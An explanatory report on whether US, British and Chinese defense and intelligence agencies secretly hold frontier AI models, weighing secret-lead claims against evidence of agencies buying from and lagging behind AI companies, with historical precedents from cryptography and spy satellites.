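# Whether defense and intelligence agencies hold undisclosed frontier AI capability

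## What it means to hold frontier AI in secret

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capability is at or near the best that exists at a given date, whether or not its maker has released it. Private companies made every publicly known frontier model. Some people believe that the US Defense Department, an American or British spy agency, or the Chinese military secretly has a model that is at least as good. Others think the agencies are customers of the AI companies and are slow to adopt their models. A third group thinks the secret is the agencies' early access to company models and what they do with them.

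Much of this disagreement turns on the word "hold". An agency could hold frontier AI in four senses:

1. It has trained a frontier model of its own (own training).
2. It has a company's frontier model running on its classified networks (hosting).
3. It can use company models before the public can (early access).
4. It has adapted or applied such models in ways nobody outside knows about (secret adaptation).

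Evidence that an agency has one form of secret capability, such as early access to a company's model, is often not evidence that it has another, such as a model it trained itself. The US National Security Agency (NSA) could use Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding flaws in software, when the public could not. Defense One (2026) relayed an official's account that the agency's red teams (staff who attack their own side's systems to find weak points) later lost access because their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. They could not have lost it that way if the NSA had built Mythos itself. A rumor that the NSA had an AI most people could not get would have been correct about early access, but it would not have been evidence that the agency had trained its own model.

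### How a frontier model is made

Building a frontier model takes large amounts of chips, electricity and data, and many researchers. The developer first collects and cleans a vast amount of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. The next stage, pre-training, is the most expensive. The model is a network of simple calculating units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. An algorithm gives the model an example, measures its error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then turns the raw model into a useful assistant, which takes less computing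 but much more human labor.

A company's total spending is much larger than the cost of one model. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

The final training run for a frontier model may take less computation than outsiders assume. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the figure in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Performing 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, about three months at ordinary efficiency. A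 rich government could buy that many chips, so the disclosure makes the idea of a government training its own frontier model somewhat less far-fetched. But one reply in the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to have used more. The figure also excludes the experiments, including failed ones, through which a company's researchers learned how to train such models.

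### Why weights without chips are worth little

Once training ends, a model is a file of weights that is easy to copy. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Using them is harder. Inference, the computation that runs a finished model on each task, requires the weights to be in the working memory of AI chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it takes thirteen of them just to hold our terabyte, and an agency with thousands of analysts needs many copies running at once. Newer models also use more computation per question because developers train them to reason at length before answering. Inference is a running expense that grows with every user, on top of the huge one-time expense of training each model.

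In 2026, the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because they had too few of the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips those versions needed. The New York Times reported this in an article that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The chips need enormous amounts of power and special liquid cooling, so an agency cannot simply install them in an old data center. Another obstacle was that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had no contract covering the NSA. Mythos could run on the previous generation of chips, though less efficiently, and the White House let the NSA keep using it to get around the shortage.

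Militaries and intelligence agencies can use open-weight models without a contract, because the developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Any agency with enough chips can run one in secret. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months on its capability index. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a well-equipped agency can have a model a few months behind the frontier without a secret project to build it. The dispute is about whether any agency has a more capable model than that.

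Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on extra data, and it costs far less than building a new one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a DeepSeek model whose fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, though larger models of similar ability probably cost orders of magnitude more to tune. Some researchers have got good results with as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. An agency's intercepted messages, satellite images and records of past operations are well suited to fine-tuning, and no company has them. An agency can also adapt a model in secret without changing its weights, by surrounding it with software that lets it search databases, use tools and pursue a task over many steps. The resulting system may do things that the same model cannot do in a public chat window.

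Fine-tuning does not turn a weak model into a frontier one, so an agency that wants to secretly adapt a frontier model must first get one from somewhere else.

### The agencies

The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. It has about three million military and civilian personnel. Its central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) in November 2026.

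In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change marks no technical milestone. Cameron Stanley, who runs the renamed Pentagon office, did speak of harnessing "sovereign Super Intelligence" in the announcement that Newsroom America carried as *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). But the same announcement describes the office's job as getting tools to troops quickly and at scale, and neither of the two programs it lists is a frontier model. They are the War Data Platform and the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform from Palantir. The office has also become less transparent. Vincent found that its website now lists only two officials,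 and Pentagon spokespeople would not tell her who runs Maven.

The NSA, part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government systems that carry secrets. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency has a key part in the government's voluntary programme for testing new AI models, and that its deputy director wants access to "all" of them.

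The CIA is a civilian agency outside the Pentagon. It recruits human sources abroad, runs covert operations and writes intelligence analysis for the president.

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the British counterpart of the NSA. The two agencies share intelligence closely within the Five Eyes alliance of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies and the public.

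The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's military. It formally serves the Chinese Communist Party and takes its orders from the party's Central Military Commission. A 2024 reorganization gave it separate forces for cyberspace, space and information networks.

### Classified networks, and why software reaches them late

A classified network is a government computer network that is not connected to the public internet and may carry secret data. A classified cloud is a data center that a company runs for such networks. The American agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud.

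The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* explains that level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified information, level 6 for classified data, and level 7 for top secret and other highly sensitive material. The level matters when officials quote large numbers of users, because the 1.3 million personnel who had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI service, by the time of that article were working at level 5, on a system that does not handle classified data. In this report, hosting begins at level 6. Eight companies had just signed agreements for levels 6 and 7.

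New software reaches classified networks slowly. These networks have no internet connection, so someone has to bring in each new version and check it on the way. Officials must also grant a system an authorization to operate, a formal security approval, before anyone may use it with real data. Classified data centers are separate from commercial ones and follow stricter security rules, and companies cannot quickly convert an ordinary data center to secret work.

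Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, available in its top secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Secretary of War Pete Hegseth tried to end such delays with the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum (2026). He wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", listed authorizations to operate among the "blockers" he wanted removed, and ordered the AI office to arrange for the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release.

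Even an office that met this target could start using the newest model weeks after paying subscribers do. An agency that gets a model early may still have no classified system able to run it. Staff can try it on an unclassified network, but former intelligence officials told the New York Times that this could expose classified information.

### The public frontier and the true one

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led the field in late 2026. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its composite index of model ability and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. Fable scored 65, against a median of 40 for comparable models, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

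The companies have stronger models than these. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which charts the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text (lower is better). 机器之心 reported that the last three points represent unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar curve, which also ended with an unreleased model from November.

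Such disclosures are rare. Pachocki wrote that the decision "took some consideration" because the numbers help competitors (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The gap between internal use and public release predates these disclosures. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it (*Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development, according to company statements cited in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Safety testing explains part of the delay. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) gave a second reason, that a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to a company if its rivals do not have it. They expected the gap to widen as models got better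 at that work.

AI companies certainly have models they have not released. If an outsider learned that an agency was using something better than any product on sale, the agency might have trained it itself, but early access to a company's unreleased model would be a simpler explanation. Unreleased models also raise the bar for an agency training its own. An agency that had built the equal of Fable 5.2 by December 2026 would have matched what anyone could buy, but would still have been behind what Anthropic had in its own laboratory.

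Early access also has limits. A 2026 executive order lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but companies' participation is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic's August model was still unreleased in early December, so an agency that relied on a one-month preview could have gone all autumn without seeing it.

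## The view that agencies secretly match or lead the companies

Some people think the agencies don't need the companies' previews because they have long had something better. In *AI and the National Security State*, the blogger godparticle writes that the Pentagon and the NSA have technology ahead of anything on the market, "usually by decades", and claims to have seen this as an employee in the late 1980s. The blogger infers from this that the NSA has its own language models. If it had trained one on everything it has intercepted, an analyst could ask who had discussed a subject without knowing any names or phone numbers. The blogger does not claim to have seen such a model.

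The forum post *A Simple Question To Quell "AGI" Hysterics* raises the fear that AI researchers are "way behind the intelligence agencies" at learning from small amounts of data. This is somewhat plausible, because code-breaking and language modeling both depend on statistical patterns in text, so cryptanalysts could have found useful methods early. But the post offers only thin evidence. It cites a passing remark by a colleague, since dead, about cryptographic work that might still be classified, and a suspicion that somebody is harassing people who promote this kind of research.

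Stronger evidence comes from Brian Drake, a former director of AI at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence-analysis service, who coordinated an operation called Sable Spear. According to Fortune (2024), a contractor used generative AI to summarize evidence for that operation in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. This makes the agency an early user, but it doesn't show that the agency had a better version of the technology than its inventors. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, in February 2019, so the basic technology was no secret.

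Other believers make more modest claims. On the forum Lemmy, the user MrPoopyButthole thought the government probably had better software than the public "but not by that much", because leaked NSA tools had turned out to be good rather than astonishing. One reply suggested that the government's advantages would be better training data, from surveillance of telephone networks, and less need to restrict what a model will do.

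### The argument in steps

These people rarely set out their reasoning in full, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Agencies have held secret technical leads before, sometimes for decades.
2. They have a strong motive to seek one in AI, and large budgets that are partly secret.
3. They can read everything outside researchers publish, and they publish little themselves.
4. A secret lead in AI would therefore look, from outside, like silence, and silence is what outsiders observe.

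Agencies do have a motive to develop frontier models in secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, argues that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, which would be a reason to build the most powerful models somewhere more secure. A US government commission on China had already recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence. But these were calls to start a project, made by people who evidently did not know of one already under way.

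Before ChatGPT was released, Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, argued in his essay *Narrow AI Nanny* that a secret government organization could absorb everyone else's advances without sharing its own, and so "would always outperform the current state of public knowledge". He thought this was most likely to happen at the NSA or in the Chinese government. He was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems for particular jobs such as surveillance or war planning, rather than a general-purpose model.

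"Always" is too strong, because reading the literature puts an organization ahead only if it can reproduce the results and then add to them. Since Turchin wrote, the leading companies have also started keeping their best methods and strongest models to themselves. They can read open research as easily as the NSA can, so they now have the advantage he described too.

An agency with no lead would also be silent, because it would have nothing to announce, so the argument depends mostly on the precedents. The most specific claim in circulation deserves a closer look before those.

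### The custom Claude

Early in 2026, a Reddit user posted *Anthropic's Custom Claude Model For The Pentagon Is 1-2 Generations Ahead*. The user guessed that the Pentagon was running "a custom maximum compute version of Claude Opus 5 or even 5.5". Anthropic's newest public Opus model at the time was Claude Opus 4.6. The post received about 1,800 points and 278 comments.

The claim rests on an interview that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave to CBS on February 27, 2026. Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk" hours earlier, which restricted military contractors from doing business with it. CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* confirms part of the claim. Amodei said that Anthropic was the first company to put its models on the classified cloud and the first to make custom models for national security.

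The rest of the Reddit user's claim comes from splicing Amodei's remarks together. The user quoted him as saying that the custom models had "revolutionized and radically accelerated" what the military can do. In the transcript, Amodei says that "this technology", meaning AI in general, *can* radically accelerate the military's work, and that officers had told him it had revolutionized what they could do. The user also took as a clue his remark that the computation going into models doubles every four months, but Amodei said this in an answer about why AI differs from aircraft.

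Months earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) had listed four improvements in these custom models. They refuse less often when given classified material, understand intelligence and defense documents better, are more proficient in languages that matter to the agencies, and interpret cybersecurity data better. When Anthropic sued the government in March 2026, its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) described the model the military was using as a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude", which means an existing model with additional training rather than a new generation.

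Another of the Reddit user's reasons was that companies always have stronger models than they sell, such as the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and was still unreleased eight months later. That is true, but it isn't evidence that the Pentagon had those models. In February 2026 the Pentagon was using OpenAI's models only on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The user also supposed that a classified cloud could give one customer unlimited computing power, but the NSA and CIA were short of chips.

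The user's most interesting reason was how harshly the government had reacted. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, and the user thought nobody would do that "over a glorified chatbot". But the dispute had a publicly known cause, which was that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

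The Pentagon's dependence on Claude also has a more ordinary explanation. An official told Axios that replacing it quickly would be difficult because the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses. The official probably wouldn't have described a gap of two generations that way. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* adds that changing the model on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The government later ordered Claude removed from its systems within six months, which would be an unlikely decision if nobody else could match its capability.

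Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 to the public in July 2026 (AINews, 2026). If the guess about Opus 5 had been right, the Pentagon would have been about five months ahead of ordinary customers, and only because Anthropic had given it early access. A copy that was not updated would soon have lost that lead. Anthropic told an appeals court that it cannot manipulate Claude once it is running on classified military networks (Newsday, 2026). A company might not be free to tell a court about a more secret arrangement, but the post contains no evidence of one.

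### Public-key cryptography

The history of cryptography gives believers a stronger argument. For most of that history, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, the information used to encrypt and decrypt them. Someone had to carry the key from one person to the other, and anyone who intercepted it could read every message encrypted with it.

James Ellis of GCHQ looked for a way around this. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces Ellis's inspiration to a wartime idea from Bell Telephone Laboratories. The person receiving a call adds noise to the line, so an eavesdropper hears only noise. The receiver then subtracts the noise to recover the message, and the sender needs no key. Ellis wrote two papers in 1970, which a director of GCHQ later published, as The Aperiodical recounts. Ellis proved that something similar was possible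 with written messages, but his scheme needed impractically large tables.

His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. In the form now called RSA, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, *n*. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to a published power, and sends only the remainder after dividing by *n*. Anyone who has the two primes can recover the message, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them from a large enough *n*.

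In 1974 a third GCHQ employee, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to create a shared key in public. They agree openly on a number *g* and a large prime. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *g*ᵃ is divided by the prime. The other picks a secret number *b* and does the same with *g*ᵇ. Each can then compute the remainder for *g*ᵃᵇ, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper who sees both transmissions has no practical way to compute it.

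Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers in California, published the public-key idea and essentially Williamson's method in 1976. They did not know of the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA in 1977. GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997, when it began to release six papers written between 1970 and 1987. Diffie accepted that the agency had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

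The security researcher Ross Anderson questioned GCHQ's claim, according to an editor's note on a copy of Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999). But the NSA had already cited all three men in a secret 1986 review, according to Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013), so GCHQ is unlikely to have made the story up afterwards.

GCHQ was six years ahead with the general idea, four with RSA and about two with the shared-key method. People often remember the lead as lasting decades, but that is how long GCHQ kept the work secret. From 1977, the secrecy hid only the fact that GCHQ had been first. GCHQ also gained little from its lead. Schneier argues that it never understood what it had, because an army can hand out keys through its chain of command and its soldiers have little need to write securely to strangers. The first military device to use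 the technique appeared in the 1980s, after academics had explained what it was good for.

### The DES cipher

A second precedent for this view involves a much longer lead. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between cash machines and its central computer. The US government advertised for a standard cipher for civilian use in May 1973 and again in August 1974, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. IBM submitted its design, the NSA advised on it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

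DES encrypts text in 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key, in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes the text with part of the key and passes it through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the numbers in the tables, and many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read encrypted messages.

Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, gave the real reason twenty years later. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that by 1974 his team knew a powerful method of breaking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and tracks the difference between the two instead of the messages themselves. Mixing in the key does not affect this difference.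 If *a* and *b* are bits of the two messages, *k* is a bit of the key and ⊕ means "add, ignoring carries", then

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

and the unknown key has dropped out. Only the S-boxes then stand in the attacker's way, and they are slightly predictable. For one S-box and one input difference, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 conceivable output differences, so a perfectly even table would produce each of them twice. In Coppersmith's example one output difference turns up eight times. An attacker who can follow such biases through enough rounds can start to deduce the key.

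The designers therefore required that no output difference occur more than eight times in 32. They also arranged the wiring so that any attack had to get through many S-boxes. As a result, the attack on DES needs about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, far more than anyone could get a bank's machine to encrypt. The number of rounds looks deliberate too. Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* points out that with fewer than sixteen rounds, the method would have been more efficient than trying every key.

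After talks with the NSA, IBM kept all this secret, because the method worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have lost the United States an advantage over other countries. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas openly in 1988. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had been working on it since 1988, published papers on it soon after. IBM and the NSA had been about sixteen years ahead.

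This episode was already a standard answer to sceptics in the 1990s. In the mailing-list exchange *Re: Key length security (calculations!)* (1994), one participant doubted that civil-service mathematicians who could not publish had got much further than the best academics. Another cited differential cryptanalysis in reply, adding that the NSA had apparently known of it even before IBM. That may be true, but Coppersmith describes a private company that had the knowledge and kept quiet for the sake of national security. The episode is therefore a better precedent for a company and an agency sharing an AI secret than for an agency working alone.

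### Spy satellites

Cryptography needed little more than clever people and paper, so it cannot show that an agency could hide something as expensive as a frontier model. Satellites are a better test. A Lemmy user called alekwithak, in the same thread as MrPoopyButthole, brought up the two space telescopes that the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites, gave to NASA in 2012. The telescopes were spares, with mirrors as wide as the Hubble Space Telescope's.

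The agencies' lead in satellite photography went back half a century. In August 1960 the CIA and the Air Force recovered their first film from a satellite called Corona, which they had disguised as a scientific project named Discoverer. By the late 1960s Corona's cameras could show objects about two metres across, which no private company's satellite could match until 1999. Staff at several large contractors kept the program secret until the government declassified it in 1995, although the public could see the launches.

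Turchin gives an older hardware example, the "bombe" that Alan Turing designed during the Second World War to test possible settings of the German Enigma cipher machine. Thousands of people worked at the British code-breaking centre, and the public did not learn what they had done until the 1970s. Believers are right that governments have kept big technical projects secret for a long time.

### Whether the precedents carry over

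| | What it took | Who else was trying | Length of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | Three GCHQ mathematicians | A few academics | 2 to 6 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | About ten IBM designers, with advice from the NSA | Hardly anyone until the 1980s | About 16 years |
| Sharp satellite images | Rockets, cameras and several large contractors | Rival governments, but no private company | About 30 years |
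| A frontier AI model | Many researchers and tens of thousands of chips | Several of the world's richest companies | None known |

The leads in the table lasted longest in fields where the fewest outsiders were competing. When DES appeared, cryptography hardly existed as an academic subject. Schneier recalls in his 2004 essay *The Legacy of DES* that no professors taught it and there were no conferences. Spy satellites had no private competitors, partly because the US government did not let American companies sell such sharp images until the 1990s. A few academics were working on public-key cryptography, and GCHQ's lead in it was gone within six years. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, especially as believers chose them because they were successes. But if the pattern holds, AI is one of the least likely fields for a long secret lead, since companies are spending tens of billions of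 dollars a year to get ahead of each other by a few months.

The agencies have also lost the conditions that once put them ahead. A reply in the forum discussion *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs* listed the NSA's advantages in twentieth-century cryptography: by far the most money, the first pick of the talent, a long head start, and an arrangement, partly voluntary and partly coercive, under which outsiders disclosed their inventions only to the agency. In AI, the companies have the money and the talent, and they had the head start.

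Even in cryptography, the NSA's lead seems to have shrunk. Schneier put it at two decades in the 1970s and perhaps "a couple of years" by 2004. He pointed to flaws in the NSA's own hash functions, which are algorithms that reduce a file to a short fingerprint. In 1999 academics found a weakness in one called SHA that the NSA said it had discovered only four years earlier. In 2004 they found weaknesses in its successor, SHA-1, that he believed the NSA had missed altogether. The competition to replace the DES encryption standard also suggests a smaller lead. The government received fifteen entries, compared with one serious entry in the 1970s, and chose a Belgian design.

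Schneier admitted that nobody outside could really know the size of the gap, and some people think it is much larger. A commenter on *Narrow AI Nanny* who had worked in cryptography said people in the field generally believed the NSA was 20 to 30 years ahead. Turchin asked whether the same was true of AI. Though impressed by the NSA, the commenter had "no reason to believe" it was, because the agency had been hiring pure mathematicians and not the engineers and programmers that AI requires.

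By 2026 people were instead asking whether the companies were ahead of the agencies. In *Dawn of the "national security" tier of AI*, a forum user asked what the point of government hackers would be if the companies in Project Glasswing, using Mythos, had more hacking power than the NSA. The NSA was also using Mythos, so it wanted a company's model even for hacking, which is much closer to its traditional work than building chatbots is.

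### What a believer can still say

A more careful version of this view could hold that an agency has a secret method rather than a giant secret model. Cocks needed no laboratory for his discovery, and perhaps a dozen people at the NSA have found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computing power. They would then not need a cluster large enough for anyone to notice. The fear that an agency secretly leads in learning from little data is a fear of this kind of discovery. Even a lead of two years, Schneier's figure for cryptography in 2004, would be enormous in AI.

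This is the strongest version of the view, and no public evidence rules it out. But a secret team would have more trouble than Cocks, who could check on paper that his method worked. A new way of training models has to be tested in experiments, and a method that works on small models often works less well on large ones. The companies are looking for the same savings, and they run such experiments all the time, with far more chips and people than a small secret team would have. A team that succeeded would also have less reason to want Mythos, unless its method helped only with some narrow task such as code-breaking or transcribing intercepted calls. An agency may well be ahead at such a task, but that would not require a frontier model.

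Someone who holds this view could also suppose that, as in the DES story, a company made the discovery and agreed to keep it quiet. This is more plausible, since AI companies already hold back their best models and some of their staff have security clearances. But then the agency would have the secret only because the company shared it.

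## The view that agencies buy frontier AI and lag behind it

Several people who have worked on AI inside the US government describe the government as a slow customer of AI companies. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's chief data scientist for operations and its first chief responsible AI officer, is probably the best informed of them. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz of a June 2026 presidential memorandum. In his, Nguyen writes that Washington, though one of the biggest buyers of frontier AI, "cannot replicate" it and would find it hard to give up. Cloud companies built the data centers, AI companies built the models, and the national security agencies depend on both.

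Nguyen argues that the government seeks leverage over these companies because it cannot outbuild them. It offers them large contracts, joint security research and warnings about foreign threats. In return, it demands that no company be able to switch off or alter a system in use without government approval. It also signs up rival companies quickly so that it does not depend on any one of them.

Secrecy rules would stop Nguyen from revealing an NSA frontier model, but they would not require him to publish an essay denying that the government could make one. Still, he might not know about a project he wasn't cleared for, or one that started after he left. He also describes the agencies as "no longer in control of the core technology, even where it remains ahead", but doesn't explain where they are ahead. He can hardly mean better models, since he thinks the agencies cannot replicate the existing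 ones. He may mean that they are ahead in how they use AI, or ahead of other countries.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser and now an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is more concerned about delay than about dependence, which is Nguyen's main subject. When the Pentagon arranged in May 2026 to put more companies' models on its classified networks, she told DefenseScoop that the step was "long overdue" and would give military staff what civilians already have in their everyday lives. She called the Pentagon "a world of paper", where much of the work is filling in rigid forms and formatting talking points, and she expected AI to help a great deal with that.

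### Early chatbots and the first large contracts

By 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot, to summarize public and commercially available information and ask follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that Osiris used models from several companies, which he declined to name. The CIA had not trained its own model for the chatbot. Mulchandani also would not say whether the agency was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks.

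Programmers call this kind of software a wrapper. It typically takes the analyst's question, adds instructions and relevant documents, sends everything to the model and displays the reply. The agency controls who can use the system and what data the model sees, but the quality of the answers depends heavily on the company's model. Reports in 2024 that the CIA had built "its own ChatGPT" could easily have given the false impression that the agency had trained its own model.

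The Pentagon started buying from the leading companies on a larger scale in 2025. On July 14, CDAO (2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The contracts were for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps. The office called this a "commercial-first approach". It was already giving the Joint Staff and the combatant commands access to many of the latest generative models through an Army service that runs on Ask Sage's software. Other staff could use models inside the Pentagon's existing data platforms, including Maven.

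A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under a contract, and actual spending can be far lower. Even if all four contracts had reached their ceilings, the total would have been $800 million, less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That sum might pay for one large training run, but not for the research behind it. The announcement is about applying the companies' technology and talent to military problems and doesn't mention training a new frontier model.

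### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025. At first, it offered only Google's Gemini (Nextgov, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). Officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Claude never arrived because Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute. ChatGPT and Grok took almost nine months to arrive.

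Deployment lagged despite strong demand. The Department of War's February 2026 press release *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than a million users after two months and promised ChatGPT to all three million personnel. Work on a military version began that month. In June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it went live on August 31, the same day that officials announced Grok.

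A former defense official who had taken part in such preparations told Nextgov that they were "arduous". Staff have to find computing power, track users and their differing security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask it. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network infrastructure, builds a closed environment for the model. The NSA then looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

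Even in a hurry, the Pentagon needed more than six months to add ChatGPT to a service that handles no classified data. That wait isn't a fair test of Hegseth's order to deploy the latest models within 30 days of release, because adding a new supplier is a bigger job than updating a model from an existing one. The announcement of ChatGPT Mil, as the Department of War calls the military version, doesn't identify the underlying model, so readers can't tell from it how far the Pentagon's version was behind the commercial one.

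GenAI.mil does ordinary work. An OpenAI official suggested that military logisticians could use ChatGPT Mil to reconcile supply and maintenance updates, and a person familiar with the company's work told Vincent that staff could use it to fill out travel forms. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists customizable workspaces and reusable "playbooks" among the features of the government version of Grok. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI said this was because ChatGPT needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. The Pentagon was looking for other tools for combat.

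### The break with Anthropic

The Pentagon depended on Anthropic for AI on its classified networks. Of the four companies that won contracts in July 2025, only Anthropic had models in the Pentagon's classified workflows, through a partnership with Palantir. Military staff used Claude inside Palantir's Maven system to analyze intelligence data, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre.

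Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute using the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused on February 26.

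Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon argued that restrictions built into a model could make a military operation fail. On March 3, Hegseth formalized Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, by September 2.

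The Pentagon looked for more suppliers, and in May 2026 it announced the agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, had their own frontier models. Nvidia makes AI chips and publishes open-weight models, which the start-up Reflection also develops. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle run data centers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He wanted both open and proprietary models so that the military would have several independent sources.

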